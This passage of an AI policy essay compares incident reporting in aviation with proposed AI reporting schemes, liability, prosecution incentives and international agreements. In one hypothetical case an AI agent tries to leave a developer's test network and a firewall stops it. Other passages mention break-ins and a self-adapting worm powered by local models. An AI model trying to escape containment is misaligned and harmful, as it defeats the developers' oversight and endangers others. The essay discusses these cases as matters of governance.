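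The answer depends on how strictly a regulator follows the model. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes enforcement as always beginning at the bottom of the pyramid, whereas Braithwaite calls this only a presumption. A regulator could start with an order to stop whenever delay might kill many people, and with persuasion otherwise. It could also move up the pyramid in response to the smaller failures that usually come before a disaster, such as skipped tests or missing logs.

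### Could fear of prosecution stop companies reporting?

A regulator wants developers to describe their mistakes in detail, but a prosecutor could use those descriptions against them. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from mistakes with holding companies to account, because the two aims call for different designs. For example, reporting for learning tends to be voluntary, and few people will choose to report a mistake if they could be fined for it.

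Aviation has the best-known solution. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction and the plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Frontier developers were in much the same position in 2026, when Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

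The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and warns whoever can fix the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, asked NASA to run the system because people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

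CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes the kind of mistake people report. A controller told its author, a pilot, to "remain clear" of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. The pilot thought the controller had said "you are cleared" and flew in.

The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule after the pilot reports it, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and the FAA had found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports a crime, such as drug running, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the person's name. The FAA's first version of the scheme, in 1975, also refused immunity for recklessness and gross negligence, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

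### Does protected reporting make flying safer?

Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month at first to more than 10,000. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, and credits the system with contributing to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The increase in reports could also reflect more flights or an easier form, as well as greater trust.

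Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 1997 freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal what incident reports said, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 Parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and barred prosecutors from using a person's report against them. Reports from flight crews then rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003).

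The reports showed that aircraft were often entering runways without permission, so the authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases among private pilots rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, possibly because reporting improved, then fell to nine in 2006. The fall is encouraging because the total number of reports stayed about the same, but the figures don't separate the campaign's effect from that of other changes.

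Prosecution seems to have had the opposite effect in the Netherlands. After police brought a case in 2000 against three controllers over a runway incident, reporting by controllers halved, according to FlightGlobal. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009) also linked tougher prosecution to less willingness to report. It draws on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, so it is better evidence of what people feared than of what they did. However, FlightGlobal later reported that European air traffic control had become safer even though incident reporting had not improved, so reporting is not the only way to make flying safer.

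### What carries over to AI

Aviation's way of handling near misses would suit AI well. If an agent tried to leave Northfield's test network and a firewall stopped it, Northfield could report the attempt to a body with no power to punish the company, and other developers could check for the same fault. GovAI proposes trying out legal protection of this kind, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

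If such a scheme copied aviation's exclusion for accidents, it would not cover the break-in at Calder. Calder needs to know what happened, and it should not lose its right to compensation because Northfield submitted a form.

Anonymity is much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but only a few companies build frontier models, so rivals could often guess who had sent a report. Aviation's penalty waiver also protects individuals, whereas one for AI could protect a company that may have profited from the risk it took. Legislators could give stronger protection to engineers than to the companies that employ them.

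The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a crime. Aviation reporting schemes can safely exclude crimes from protection because few honest mistakes by pilots are crimes. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, however, could make a developer criminally liable for a hack that it had only "reason to know" was possible. A reporting scheme that excluded crimes would then not protect the careless developers whose mistakes others most need to hear about. Congress could avoid this by limiting the offence to recklessness. Alternatively, it could follow Denmark, which protects the report itself but lets prosecutors use evidence they find elsewhere.

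Prosecution can encourage reporting if it targets concealment. Suppose reporting an incident would cost Northfield $50 million in fines and lawsuits, and officials would discover a hidden incident one time in five. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $250 million to make reporting cheaper on average. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, a penalty above $50 million would be enough.

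### When the work moves abroad

Northfield could avoid some of these laws by moving its researchers to a country without them, but it would lose time and staff and would still need advanced chips. If it kept selling its models in Europe, the AI Act would still apply, because the Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market. Rules about internal research would be easier to escape, since a laboratory that is automating its own work may have nothing to sell for months.

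Moving abroad would also make liability and criminal law harder to enforce against Northfield. Calder could win its case in an American court and still collect nothing if Northfield had no assets in the United States. Prosecutors would need another government to hand over Northfield's executives.

Some activity doesn't depend on a developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Licensing rules and prison sentences in one country can't recall a model already published in another.

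An international agreement could make restrictions worthwhile that no country would adopt alone. For example, two countries might each create half of a danger that has an expected cost of $100 billion to each of them. Strict rules would cost a country $60 billion and remove its half of the danger, saving each country $50 billion. A country acting alone would therefore lose $10 billion. If both acted, each would spend $60 billion and save $100 billion, gaining $40 billion. However, each would gain $50 billion if only the other acted, so both would be tempted to cheat.

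Aviation shows that countries can agree on reporting more easily than on punishment. According to Christensen, a 2003 EU directive required confidential, non-punitive reporting and required member states to exchange information from their databases. But national criminal law still applied, and six years later Houtman found that Dutch pilots and controllers were worried about prosecution. A treaty on AI incidents could face the same problem if one country protected a report and another prosecuted the company that sent it.

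Restrictions on development would also need checks that each side trusted. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect, but inspectors could not tell from outside a building full of permitted chips whether people still supervised the research there. To verify a limit on automated research, governments would have to let inspectors into the companies and give them access to records that both the companies and their governments would prefer to keep secret.
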